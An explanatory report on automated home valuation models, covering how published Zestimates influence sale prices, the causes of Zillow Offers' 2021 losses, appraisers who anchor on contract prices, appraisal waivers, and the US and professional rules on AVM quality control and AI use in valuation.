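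The most useful evidence would come from measuring reliance repeatedly, since it should rise in the years after the published error falls if Malik and Manzoor are right. Distinguishing 15 percent reliance from 20 percent with their method would take roughly 27,000 sales in each period, about 11 times as many as they had. A more direct test would randomly vary the width of the displayed range without changing the estimate. If narrower ranges bring sale prices closer to the estimates, people respond to claimed accuracy. Malik and Manzoor report that reliance varied with the width of the range, but homes with narrow ranges differ from other homes in many ways.

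### Remedies

Hiding some estimates would show how large the true error is. Suppose Zillow kept its estimates private for a random 1 percent of the 116 million homes it values. If 4 percent of homes sell in a year, that would produce about 46,000 sales a year for testing. If sale prices move 15 percent of the way toward published estimates, a typical error of 10 percent for the hidden homes would appear as 8.5 percent for the others. Zillow would have to save the hidden estimates before the homes were listed. Published estimates would still influence the hidden homes' sale prices somewhat, because buyers can look up the neighbors' values.

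Malik and Manzoor also suggest training only on sales of homes with hidden estimates. That would remove most of the influence from the training data, but in this example it would also discard 99 percent of the sales. Hiding many more estimates would hurt some buyers and sellers. *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a release from INFORMS, a professional association for operations research, reports that the study that found benefits to Pittsburgh's buyers and sellers also found that many benefited from inaccurate estimates. Buyers were better off for 73 percent of the homes that Zillow overvalued, and sellers for 44 percent of those it undervalued. These modeled figures suggest that a small hidden sample is better than a large one.

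Silaghi and colleagues propose publishing estimates only for owners who opt in. In their model, this would remove at most about half of the price inflation that errors cause, because underestimates would still push prices up. Owners would also be more likely to opt in if they liked their estimate, so the published estimates would tend to be high.

**Discounting influenced sales** is cheaper, because a company can correct the prices it already has:

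price without the estimate = (sale price − reliance × estimate) ÷ (1 − reliance)

For the home that sold for $303,000 with a $320,000 estimate, correcting for 15 percent reliance gives the right value, $300,000. If reliance had been 50 percent, the home would have sold for $310,000, and a correction that still assumed 15 percent would give about $308,200, leaving most of the error. A single figure for reliance would therefore work worst for cheap homes, where Malik and Manzoor found the strongest influence. The correction also magnifies chance variation in the sale price, by 18 percent at 15 percent reliance and by 100 percent at 50 percent. Giving influenced sales less weight in training wouldn't help much, since nearly every home has a published estimate.

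**Widening the ranges** would address overconfidence directly. At 15 percent reliance, a range that Zillow bases on influenced prices should be about 18 percent wider to reflect the true error. In Malik and Manzoor's example with million-dollar homes, publishing the true error would reduce reliance from 50 to 22 percent. The estimates would be no more accurate, and buyers who look only at the central figure would ignore the change. A company that earns money from visitors also has little reason to report a larger error than its competitors do. Results from a hidden sample would make the wider ranges easier to justify and would show how much wider they need to be.

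## Why did Zillow lose money buying homes at its own prices?

When a Zestimate is too high, the cost usually falls on a buyer or seller who trusted it. From 2018 to 2021, Zillow also bought, renovated and resold homes through a business called Zillow Offers. It based its purchase prices largely on its own models, so it bore the cost when they were wrong. In 2021 the division that ran Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax.

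Zillow has blamed the losses on bad forecasts of home prices and a backlog of renovations. Investors who are suing the company mainly blame managers, who they say raised the model's prices to buy more homes. Another explanation is that sellers accepted only the most generous offers.

### From launch to closure

Zillow Offers opened in April 2018. According to Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a filing in the investors' lawsuit, the company wanted to make a small profit on each of a very large number of homes. It told investors to expect a return within 2 percent of breakeven. According to its annual report, Zillow sold 5,337 homes in 2020, when the pandemic stopped its purchases for several months, and 15,436 in 2021.

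In the second quarter of 2021 the return was 5.76 percent, well above the target, partly because home prices had risen faster than expected. Zillow then bought homes much faster. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On October 18 it stopped signing new contracts, and on November 2 it announced it would close the business. That day Zillow (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million, forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses for the fourth quarter, and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff.

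The write-down reduced the recorded value of Zillow's homes to what the company expected to sell them for, minus selling costs. Zillow held about 10,000 homes, so the reduction averaged roughly $30,000 a home. The November figures were forecasts, and some were wrong. The table compares them with the results in Zillow (2022), a letter to shareholders.

| Fourth quarter of 2021 | Forecast in November | Result |
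|---|---|---|
| Write-downs | $240–265 million | $93 million |
| Homes sold | About 5,000 | 8,353 |
| Average return on homes sold, before interest | −5% to −7% | −6.2% |

Write-downs were smaller because homes resold for more than Zillow had expected. The average return, a loss of $24,738 per home, was still close to the forecast because it includes losses on homes that Zillow had already written down in the third quarter.

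### Forecasting prices months ahead

A Zestimate is an estimate of a home's current price, but for Zillow Offers, Zillow had to predict what the home would sell for after renovating and relisting it. Fortune (2021) quoted Barton, the chief executive, as saying that the program depended on accurate forecasts "three to six months in the future."

Even a perfect estimate of today's price isn't enough, because the resale price also depends on how the market moves before the sale. Suppose Zillow correctly values a home at $400,000 and plans to sell it in five months. If it expects prices to rise 1.5 percent a month, it expects to sell for about $430,900. If prices rise only 0.5 percent a month, it gets about $410,100, nearly 5 percent less than it expected, even though prices rose.

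On its November 2021 earnings call, Zillow (2021) told analysts that its forecasts had failed to keep up with rapid price increases early in the year, and that price growth then slowed sharply. An analyst pointed out that most price indexes were still rising and asked whether the problem was the market or the forecasts. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said it was the forecasts. Inman (2021) quoted him as saying that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible."

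Buying more homes doesn't reduce this risk, because a mistake about the whole market affects every home at once. The average error it causes per home is the same for 10 homes as for 10,000. Errors on individual homes almost cancel out if they are independent. If they are typically 5 percent, the average error over 9,680 homes is about 0.05 percent.

That made Zillow's plans for growth dangerous. According to the investors' complaint, it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. If each home cost $400,000 and sold five months after purchase, Zillow would own about $10 billion of homes at any time, and a 5 percent error in the market forecast would cost it $500 million. Zillow's main business, its websites and advertising, earned $545 million before tax in all of 2021. Barton told analysts that the company could probably solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but couldn't justify the capital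 it would have to risk.

Forecasting explains why the returns swung from a large gain to a large loss within two quarters, but it explains less well why Zillow bought so many homes just before the loss. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reported on a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and was trying to sell. The study concluded that the company had overpaid so heavily in some cities that even a mild cooling of the market would hurt it. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, since homes that Zillow bought cheaply would tend to sell sooner and drop out of the listings. Still, heavy overpayment in particular cities suggests that a mistake about the national market wasn't the only cause.

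### Which sellers accept

A company can lose money buying homes at an unbiased model's estimates even if the market behaves as expected. Suppose ten homes are each worth $300,000 after the buyer's costs. The model values five at $315,000 and five at $285,000, so its average estimate is correct and each error is 5 percent. The owners know what their homes are worth, so if the company offers the model's estimates, the five with high estimates accept and the other five refuse. The company pays $15,000 too much for every home it buys.

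Owners are more likely to accept an offer when it is too high, which economists call adverse selection. A company can protect itself by offering less than the estimate, but only if sellers will accept a lower price for a quick and certain sale. The table compares owners who insist on full value with owners who would take 5 percent less to sell quickly, assuming that the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percent.

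| Discount from the estimate | Full-value owners who accept | Average price paid, relative to value | Quick-sale owners who accept | Average price paid, relative to value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | +4.0% | 84% | +1.4% |
| 5% | 16% | +2.6% | 50% | −1.0% |
| 10% | 2% | +1.9% | 16% | −2.4% |

If owners insist on full value, the company overpays at every discount, and a larger discount only reduces the number of homes it buys. If owners want a quick sale, a 5 percent discount lets it buy at 1 percent below value on average. But if the model's errors had a standard deviation of 10 percent instead of 5, the company would overpay these same owners by 3 percent at the same discount.

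Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied how iBuyers dealt with this problem in their early years, mostly from 2013 to 2018, in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult*. The iBuyers paid 3.6 percent less than other buyers for similar homes in the same zip code, or about $9,000 less on an average home. They resold about half of their homes within three months and three-quarters within six, at a gross profit of around 5 percent before their costs.

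iBuyers were also selective. Recorded features and location explained over 80 percent of the variation in the prices of iBuyers' homes, compared with 68 percent for other sales. In the markets where they operated, they bought none of the quarter of homes that were hardest to value from records. They earned their lowest returns on the relatively hard-to-value homes they did buy. This is what one would expect if the companies knew that sellers had better information. Sellers know more partly because a fast offer leaves no time for a thorough inspection, so the company relies on what the seller reports (Zhang, Lu and Gui, *iBuyer vs Agent*).

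Buchak and colleagues then built a model of a housing market to estimate how much each part of the business matters. In the model, iBuyers have about 5 percent of sales. If they lose the ability to tell good homes from bad ones, their share falls to just above 1 percent. If they take 90 days to close a purchase instead of 15, their share falls to zero, because a fast sale is the service they offer. One of the researchers, writing for Columbia Business School, puts the dangerous level of valuation error at just above 5 percent of a home's value.

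A hot market is also bad for iBuyers. When the researchers simulated a market in which an ordinary listing sells in about 30 days, owners of good homes had little reason to accept a discount. The iBuyers' share fell almost to zero, and about 80 percent of the homes they bought after judging them to be in good condition needed repairs. This is like moving from the right side of the table above to the left. At a 5 percent discount, the company goes from paying 1 percent too little to paying 2.6 percent too much, even though its model is just as accurate.

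The housing market was very hot in 2021. In June, the median listed home found a buyer in under 30 days in 67 percent of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5 percent a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues argue that an iBuyer should have bought fewer homes in these conditions, but Zillow bought more. They made this argument only after Zillow's exit, though their 2020 draft had already described the trade-off between speed and accuracy. They decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded.

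Zillow said that only about 10 percent of the serious sellers who requested an offer accepted one. That makes substantial adverse selection possible but doesn't prove it, because an owner may turn down a fair offer to try the open market. A better test would compare the homes Zillow bought with homes in the same places and months whose owners refused its offer and later sold to someone else. If Zillow's forecasts were too high for the homes it bought but right on average for the others, adverse selection would be the likely reason. If they were equally high for both groups, the forecasts were at fault.

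### Project Ketchup

To set its offers, Zillow at first had a pricing expert adjust the Zestimate for each home, then used computer models to predict how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets, without an expert's adjustment.

The investors allege that managers then began raising offers across the board. *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2022), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out their account, which relies partly on unnamed former employees. In that account, Zillow was missing its purchase targets by early 2021 and falling behind Opendoor and Offerpad. It responded with "Project Ketchup," a pun on catching up. Managers allegedly added overlays, which were blanket adjustments on top of the prices that the algorithm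 and the pricing analysts had produced. The 2022 order puts the average increase at 4 to 8 percent between about June and August 2021. A later order in the case, reprinted with the Ninth Circuit's *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), gives a maximum of 7 percent.

Zillow doesn't deny that people raised the prices. It disputes what this meant.

| | Zillow's account | Investors' allegation |
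|---|---|---|
| Reason for the increases | To keep up with fast-rising home prices | To buy more homes and catch up with rivals |
| Nature of the increases | Part of the pricing models | Human decisions that overrode the models |
| Why purchases grew | Better pricing models and strong demand | Higher offers |

In its 2026 petition, Zillow says it made the adjustments to avoid offering sellers too little, and that they "began to overshoot the mark" when the market cooled in the summer of 2021. The investors' complaint partly supports this, since it says Zillow had concluded that it was underestimating price growth. If a company is also missing its purchase targets because its offers are too low, an overlay that raises them fixes both problems, and the company may be slow to lower them again. The Real Deal (2021) quoted Zillow's chief financial officer, Allen Parker: "We made a decision that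 we needed to increase our acquisition pace."

At 7 percent, the alleged overlay on a $400,000 home would be $28,000, slightly more than Zillow's average loss on the homes it sold in the fourth quarter. The overlays didn't necessarily cause the whole loss, though. Without them, Zillow would not have bought many of those homes, and some increase was probably justified while prices were rising quickly.

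Overlays also interact with adverse selection. In the earlier table, a company that offers 5 percent below its estimate to owners who insist on full value buys 16 percent of the homes and overpays by 2.6 percent. If managers add 7 points to every offer, the company buys 66 percent and overpays by 4.8 percent. The average overpayment less than doubles, but the total loss on the same number of offers is more than seven times as large.

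According to the complaint, Zillow's purchases also rose about fourfold, from an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the overlays to 7,359 in the three quarters after. The similarity to the example is a coincidence. The overlays can't explain the whole increase, because the earlier period was autumn and winter, when the housing market is slower, and Zillow was still recovering from its pandemic pause.

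Zillow's internal records could help distinguish between the two accounts. If the overlays were meant to correct the forecasts, they should have been largest in the cities where recent resale prices had most exceeded Zillow's predictions, and should have shrunk as those gaps closed. If managers set them to meet purchase targets, the overlays should have been larger when purchases were further below target.

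### What the courts have decided

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The lead plaintiff, Jeremy Jaeger, says Zillow misled shareholders in August and September 2021 by crediting its growth to better pricing models and customer demand while concealing the overlays. In December 2022 the district court refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge must treat the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so the ruling shows only that they would make a valid case if proven.

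In August 2024 the same court let Jaeger sue on behalf of everyone who bought Zillow shares between August 5 and November 2, 2021, and lost money because of the alleged deception. Zillow appealed, arguing that its autumn announcements had not mentioned overlays, so the fall in its share price that followed couldn't show what would have happened if it had disclosed them earlier. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in September 2025. It held that the later announcements had revealed enough about Zillow's pricing problems for the shareholders to proceed as a group, but it did not decide whether Zillow had deceived anyone.

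In June 2026, Zillow asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case. The justices refused on October 5, according to the docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). The refusal is not a ruling on the merits, and it lets the group lawsuit go ahead.

### The renovation backlog

Zillow said it paused purchases in October 2021 because of the backlog. Its third-quarter revenue from selling homes was $1.2 billion, below the forecast of about $1.45 billion, because it couldn't renovate and resell homes fast enough. It blamed shortages of labor and supplies, but Parker also admitted that the company had overestimated how quickly it could expand. Once it stopped signing new contracts, it caught up somewhat, completing 39 percent more renovations in the fourth quarter than in the third.

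The investors also attribute the backlog to Project Ketchup. They allege that Zillow tried to recover the cost of its higher offers by ordering less work on each home and paying contractors less for it, and that many contractors then turned down jobs. If so, the overlays worsened the backlog both by adding homes and by reducing the number of contractors willing to repair them.

But the backlog can't account for most of the write-down. Zillow said it took the $304 million charge because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. A delay adds interest, taxes and upkeep, but interest for the whole division was only $15.7 million that quarter. The delay mattered more for risk, because prices could depart from the forecast in each extra month. It also meant that Zillow discovered its pricing errors only after agreeing to buy thousands more homes.

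### Other iBuyers

Zillow's competitors faced the same slowdown, so their results help show how much of Zillow's loss was due to the market. Buchak and colleagues note that other iBuyers seem to have cut their purchases in late 2021, while Zillow was still expanding. This suggests that Zillow's own decisions, particularly its rush to grow, were a large part of the reason it got into trouble first.

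But caution in 2021 didn't protect the others for long. In 2022 mortgage rates rose sharply and the market cooled much more than it had the year before. Opendoor reported a net loss of about $1.4 billion for that year, and Offerpad reported a net loss of about $149 million. Redfin closed its home-buying unit in November. Opendoor and Offerpad survived, but they bought far fewer homes in 2023 and 2024 than during the boom. Net losses include overheads as well as losses on homes, so these figures don't measure pricing errors directly. But they suggest that a company can avoid Zillow's mistakes and still lose a lot of money when the whole market cools.

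Better valuation would give iBuyers only limited help. In the model by Buchak and colleagues, even iBuyers with perfect technology would handle only about 20 percent of sales. An owner can live in a home while waiting for a buyer, but an iBuyer has to leave it empty, pay for its upkeep and risk leaks going unnoticed.

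## Do human reviewers correct the models' errors?

People changed a model's values in two of the cases described earlier, and neither case was encouraging. Cook County's staff adjusted values by hand under a system that overvalued cheap homes, and Zillow's overlays raised its offers shortly before it lost money. But neither case is a good test of what a trained valuer can do after visiting a home.

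Someone who walks through a home can see a new kitchen or a leaking roof that the model's records leave out. A local valuer may also know that buyers dislike a certain layout or avoid a noisy corner.

A valuer who is no more accurate than the model can still improve the estimate if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each is typically off by 10 percent. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their two figures is typically off by 7.1 percent. If the valuer sees the model's figure first and stays close to it, so that the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 9.5 percent, an improvement of only half a percentage point. A review can become less useful in much the same way when the valuer knows the agreed price, depends on a client who wants the deal to close, or is short of time.

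### Appraisers who know the price

When someone buys a home with a US mortgage, the appraiser normally sees the contract, including the price. In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) looked at 17 million purchase loans that Fannie Mae bought between 1992 and 2015. Fewer than 4 percent had an appraisal below the sale price.

That figure leaves out many low appraisals, because the buyer and seller often cut the price after a low appraisal, and sometimes the sale falls through. The researchers therefore also examined 3.75 million purchase appraisals from 2013 to 2015, including those for loans that never closed. Of these, 7.6 percent were below the contract price. If buyers pay about market value on average, independent appraisals should fall below the price roughly half the time.

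To find out how appraisers would have valued homes without knowing the contract price, Eriksen and colleagues studied 8,533 foreclosed homes that Fannie Mae sold between 2012 and 2015. Fannie Mae hired an appraiser to value each home before listing it. Once a buyer agreed to a price, the buyer's lender hired another appraiser, who knew that price. The two appraisals were about 82 days apart on average, and nobody repaired or altered the homes in between.

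Both appraisers worked from comparable sales. The table shows how often the figure at each stage was at or above the contract price.

| Stage | Price unknown | Price known |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the chosen sales | 68% | 81% |
| Average after adjustments | 54% | 82% |
| Final appraised value | 45% | 93% |

The foreclosed homes were often among the cheapest in their neighborhoods, so the sales chosen for comparison tended to be of better homes. Appraisers should have adjusted those prices down, and they did when they didn't know the contract price. Appraisers who knew it made smaller reductions. They also almost always gave extra weight to the higher adjusted prices if the average was still below the contract price, but rarely did so if it was already high enough.

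Appraisals by people who knew the price were on average 5.7 percent higher than appraisals by people who did not, or 4.2 percent higher after adjusting for the rise in local prices between the two visits. In the published version of the paper, Eriksen and colleagues put the difference at 4.2 to 8.3 percent.

In the study, 55 percent of the appraisals made without the contract were below the contract price, compared with only 7 percent of those made with it. Even if a contract price is good evidence of what a home is worth, appraisers giving it weight as evidence can't explain this difference, because an appraisal that starts below the price stays below it unless the contract price gets all the weight. For example, if an appraiser would have said $285,000 and then learns that the buyer has agreed to pay $300,000, giving the two figures equal weight produces $292,500, which is still below the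 contract price.

Incentives are a more likely explanation. An appraisal at or above the contract price lets the sale go ahead, while a lower one causes extra work and may end the sale. Before 2009, lenders could choose their appraisers directly, and some appraisers lost business for reporting low values. A code of conduct adopted that year barred lenders from influencing appraisals. The share of Fannie Mae's loans with appraisals at or above the sale price fell from 98 percent in 2007 to about 94 percent in 2009, but had risen to 96 percent by 2015.

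Foreclosures are unusual, and prices were fairly steady in those years, but the final appraisals for the foreclosed homes were very similar to the 3.75 million others. Appraisers don't always confirm the agreed price. During the 2021 boom, some appraisals came in below it.

### How reliable is an inspection?

Two appraisers, one earlier and one later, visited each of the same 8,533 homes and rated its condition on a six-point scale. They gave the same rating only 55.9 percent of the time. They would have agreed about 47 percent of the time by chance, given how often the earlier and later appraisers used each rating. Of the 909 homes that the earlier appraiser rated as having obvious deferred maintenance, the later one gave the same rating to 7 percent and called 15 percent well maintained. The two appraisers also disagreed on the number of bedrooms in 8.7 percent of homes.

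Knowing the price explains a small part of this, since the later appraisers gave slightly better ratings on average. Eriksen and colleagues mostly blame unclear definitions. An appraiser may notice a bad roof and allow for it in the value even if the rating doesn't reflect it. But an AVM gets only the rating, so inspections may improve AVMs less than expected until the ratings become more consistent.

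### Appraisals as training data and as a benchmark

A model trained on purchase appraisals instead of sale prices would also value homes several percent too high. Nineteen percent of the appraisers who knew the contract price copied it, and an appraisal copied this way adds no information about value beyond the price itself.

Testing an AVM against these appraisals also gives a misleading measure of its accuracy. If an AVM correctly values a home at $300,000 and the appraiser reports $312,000, the test counts the AVM as about 4 percent too low. An AVM that used the contract price as an input would match the appraisals much better without being a better model.

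It's also misleading to compare how close appraisals and AVM estimates come to the sale price when the appraisers have already seen the contract. Of the appraisals made with the contract in hand, 84 percent were within 10 percent of the contract price, compared with 61 percent of those made without it. The 61 percent is the fairer comparison for an AVM, and it is close to the 63 percent that Zillow reported in July 2025 for unlisted homes, which it valued without inspecting them.

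This comparison is rough. Foreclosed homes are probably harder to value than most, which makes the appraisers look worse. But Fannie Mae used the early appraisals to help market the homes, so the appraisals may have influenced the sale prices. A proper test would have appraisers and an AVM value the same random sample of homes before anyone listed them, then compare both sets of estimates with the later sale prices.

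Loan defaults provide some evidence that models can catch appraisers' errors. Eriksen and colleagues cite a 2003 study of Alaskan mortgages by LaCour-Little and Malpezzi, which used a hedonic model to judge appraisals and found more defaults where appraisals were too high. They also cite work by Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao on cash-out refinancing loans. Appraisals for those loans often exceeded the researchers' own estimates, and loans on the overvalued homes were more likely to default.

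These studies don't show that an AVM alone predicts default better than an appraisal alone. Borrowers who need a high appraisal may be short of money anyway, which would raise their default rate even if the appraisal were right. But a lender can use the gap between the appraisal and the AVM's estimate as a warning if the AVM wasn't trained mainly on appraisals and the appraiser hasn't seen the estimate.

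### Mortgages without an appraisal

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac often let lenders skip the appraisal. The lender enters the purchase price or an estimated value into the company's underwriting software, which either accepts that value or requires an appraisal. According to the Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026), these waivers have gone mainly to refinancing loans that are small relative to the home's value, for borrowers with a payment record and homes already in the companies' databases.

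The Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Waiver Rates in a Post-Pandemic World* (2025) reports that waivers peaked at nearly half of the two companies' loans in March 2021 and had fallen to 16 percent by June 2025. The share then rose to about 23 percent in October 2025, according to Working RE's *2026 Market Update*, and to 28 percent in March 2026. The table breaks the figures down, with purchase figures from the Appraisal Institute's *Residential Appraisals in 2026* (2026) and *Purchase Appraisal Waivers* (2025). The Institute represents appraisers, who lose work to waivers, but the counts come from AEI.

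| Share of loans with a waiver | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases, September 2025 | 11.9% | 16.5% |
| Purchases, February 2026 | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| Refinancing without cash out, March 2026 | 48% | 52% |
| All loans, March 2026 | 25% | 32% |

The rules for purchases have also loosened. Independent Banker reports that in 2025 the largest purchase loan eligible for an appraisal waiver rose from 80 to 90 percent of the home's value. By March 2026, about 9 percent of Fannie Mae's purchase loans in that range had waivers, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

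These larger loans leave less room for error. In the earlier example of a home valued at $300,000 but worth $270,000, a default left the lender about $30,000 short on an 80 percent loan. On a 90 percent loan, the shortfall would be about $60,000. Borrowers usually need private mortgage insurance for loans above 80 percent, and it would cover some of that shortfall.

An appraisal might not prevent such a loss. If the buyer had agreed to pay $300,000, an appraiser who saw the contract would probably have confirmed that price. Fannie Mae has questioned how far appraisals provide "a meaningful check on risk," given that more than 90 percent come in at or above the contract price. It also benefits from this argument because it promotes alternatives to appraisals, which it estimates have saved borrowers $3 billion since 2018. It got that figure by multiplying 5.34 million loans by an appraisal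 fee of about $550. The Appraisal Institute objects that Fannie Mae hasn't said whether it subtracted what borrowers paid for the alternatives.

The savings and waiver counts don't measure how often these loans default. A low default rate wouldn't prove waivers harmless, because the companies grant them mainly to borrowers who were unlikely to default anyway. Comparing purchase loans for 80 to 90 percent of a property's value made shortly before and after the 2025 change would be more informative, but those loans are still too new to show much.

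For some loans, someone visits the home to collect data, and the company accepts the lender's value without an appraisal. In March 2026 this covered between 2 and 6 percent of loans, depending on the company and the type of loan. The approach avoids pressure on an appraiser to reach the contract price, but it depends on the visitor recording the home's condition more consistently than appraisers have. Lenders also have a practical reason to want such options. McNamara (2026) reported in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* that two lenders were relying on waivers and in-house teams to avoid delays and higher fees as the number of appraisers shrinks.

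### Tax appeals

Appeals let owners tell the tax office about defects missing from its records, but some groups of owners appeal more than others. In Cook County, owners of expensive homes appeal more often than owners of cheap ones, and white owners appeal and win more often than Black and Hispanic owners.

A simple example shows how appeals affect tax bills when every decision is correct. Suppose a town has 100 homes worth $150,000 each and 100 worth $600,000 each. In both groups, the office values half the homes 10 percent too high and half 10 percent too low. Among owners of overvalued homes, 10 percent in the cheaper group and 40 percent in the more expensive group appeal, and the office corrects all of their valuations.

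| | Cheap homes | Expensive homes |
|---|---|---|
| Average valuation ratio before appeals | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average valuation ratio after appeals | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| Average size of error after appeals | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Change in average tax bill | +1.2% | −0.3% |

The values are more accurate in both groups, but owners of cheap homes now pay more than their share. If owners in both groups appealed at the same rate, appeals would not change each group's share in this town, and would make assessments less regressive in a town where the office overvalued cheap homes more often.

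Liu found that appeals didn't undo the gain from Chicago's new model, but they may still have made assessments more regressive. The study compares changes over time, so its estimate would exclude any regressive effect that was the same size before and after the reform.

An office can make its corrections depend less on who complains. For example, if an owner proves that the records overstate the size of every unit in a building, the office can correct the records for all the units, including those whose owners never appealed. It could also find and check homes similar to those whose owners won appeals.

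### Rules that require a valuer's judgement

The International Valuation Standards Council's standards apply wherever a law, a professional body or a contract adopts them. The current edition, *International Valuation Standards* (2024), took effect in January 2025. It says that no model, "for example an automated valuation model," can produce a compliant valuation unless a valuer applies professional judgement. The valuer must understand how the model operates, and someone must test it for accuracy. A lender may still use the model's estimate by itself, but can't call it a compliant valuation.

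A draft of the next edition would keep this rule and apply it more broadly. IVSC's *IVS Exposure Draft Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains that the separate definition of an AVM was removed as outdated because the rule covers every kind of model. The draft also redefines professional judgement as the valuer's own, to make clear that an AI system can't supply it. Valuers could use tools whose reasoning they can't readily explain or verify, but they would have to apply quality controls, disclose significant use of AI and remain responsible for the result. Comments closed in April 2026. The final text is due in January 2027 and would take effect a year later, according to Acts Online's *IVSC Issues Exposure Draft for 2028 International Valuation Standards* (2026).

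The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body whose members include property valuers in many countries, has rules on AI that have been binding since March 9, 2026. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets them out. When an AI system's output materially affects a surveyor's work, the rules require a written decision on whether the output is reliable enough to use. The decision must list the assumptions, any concerns and whether anything could lessen those concerns. A named, qualified surveyor must write the decision or supervise its writing, and accept responsibility for it.

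A firm that produces thousands of automated values doesn't have to do this for each one, but it must check random samples at regular intervals. The standard doesn't specify how large the samples should be, although their size affects how likely the firm is to find errors. If 2 percent of the values contain a serious error, a sample of 50 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance. Even then, a checker working from a desk is unlikely to recognize the error if the problem is inside the house.

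The best argument for these rules is accountability. A client who suspects a mistake can ask a particular person to explain the decision, and that person has a reason to look for problems before signing. RICS argues that an AI system can't take responsibility for the result. Both bodies have an interest in keeping valuers involved, but the argument could still be sound.

The rules' main weakness is that they require judgement without requiring evidence that it makes values more accurate. Appraisers who confirm contract prices are also applying professional judgement, and they make the value a worse check on the loan. Valuers face a similar temptation to defer to a model's figure, since agreeing takes less work than explaining a disagreement, though the research on contract prices doesn't prove that they will. A surveyor can also sign for an opaque model's output without a good way to check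 it.

Eriksen and colleagues suggest withholding the contract price from appraisers and letting them report a range of plausible values instead of a single figure. Someone else could check the contract for concessions after the appraiser has submitted a value. The same approach would work for models. The valuer would inspect the home and record a value before seeing the AVM's estimate, then explain any later change. If the firm keeps the valuer's initial value, the AVM's estimate and the final value, it can later compare them with sale prices to find out whether its reviewers are improving the estimates.

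## What do the quality-control rules require, and what have they achieved?

Since October 1, 2025, a federal rule has required US mortgage lenders to control the quality of the AVMs they use. None of the rule's five requirements includes a number. Each lender decides how accurate an AVM must be and must show that it has a reasonable way of checking.

### From statute to rule

In the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, Congress set four requirements for AVMs used in mortgage lending and told regulators to put them into effect. According to the Federal Register, six agencies proposed a rule nearly 13 years later, in June 2023, then adopted the final version in August 2024 and gave lenders until October 2025 to comply.

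Banks had guidance in the meantime. In December 2010 four of the agencies issued the appraisal guidelines described earlier, and an appendix on AVMs treats written policies for choosing, using and validating the models as sound banking practice. In 2011 two bank regulators added guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. A third regulator adopted this guidance in 2017. It covered all the models a bank used and described how to test and validate them.

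The guidance may explain part of the 13-year delay, since regulators could already examine how a bank used its AVMs. The need for six agencies to agree on one text may also have contributed. Both explanations are inferences from the dates, and drafting problems seem a weak explanation because the final rule adds so little detail to the statute.

The delay probably mattered most for nonbank mortgage companies, because they could consult the bank guidance but didn't have to follow it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's own regulator had given them separate guidance on models. Even so, in March 2021, when nearly half of their loans had appraisal waivers, regulators still hadn't issued a rule to implement the requirements Congress had listed in 2010.

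### The five requirements

A lender must have "policies, practices, procedures, and control systems" to ensure that its AVMs meet standards designed for five purposes. Control systems include audits, risk reviews and the information systems a lender uses to measure performance. The rule covers the lender's process, so one badly wrong estimate doesn't by itself show that the lender broke it.

The standards must first ensure "a high level of confidence" in the estimates. A lender would normally do this by testing a model against sale prices and limiting the forecast standard deviation (FSD), the expected spread of prices around an estimate. The rule doesn't set this limit, so one lender might accept an FSD of up to 10 percent and another up to 20 percent, and both could argue that they comply.

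The rule also requires lenders to protect against the manipulation of data, a term it doesn't define. A loan officer might change a home's recorded floor area before running the model. In the earlier example of a hedonic regression, entering 1,700 square feet instead of 1,500 raises a $302,000 estimate by about $23,500. A lender can guard against this by restricting who may edit the inputs and keeping a log of every run. The log would also show whether anyone tried several models and kept the highest value. The lender has much less control over the data a vendor used to build the model.

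The third requirement is to "seek to avoid" conflicts of interest. The 2023 proposal left out "seek to," but the agencies restored the words to match the statute after two commenters noticed. Lenders therefore have to try to avoid conflicts, and a lender could meet this duty by keeping staff who earn commissions on loans from helping to choose the model. Some conflicts are harder to remove. For example, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac promote appraisal waivers and also run the models that help decide which loans get them.

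The fourth requirement is random sample testing and reviews. The rule sets no sample size or schedule, and doesn't specify what a lender should compare the estimates with. Refinancing and home equity loans produce no new sale price, so a lender that tests a random sample of them needs appraisals or some other substitute. Small samples also give imprecise results. If 63 percent of a model's estimates are within 10 percent of the sale price, a lender that checks 50 of them could easily get any result from 50 to 76 percent. With 1,000 estimates, the range narrows to between 60 and 66 percent.

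One commenter wanted guidance on whether AVMs should use pricing information, which could include asking prices. The agencies decided not to issue further guidance, so a lender can comply without testing listed and unlisted homes separately.

The agencies added the fifth requirement, compliance with applicable nondiscrimination laws, under a clause that let them include other factors. Those laws already applied to AVMs, but according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the agencies wanted to make lenders more aware of them and to separately require procedures for complying. They also warned that a single biased model could do widespread harm because it values so many homes.

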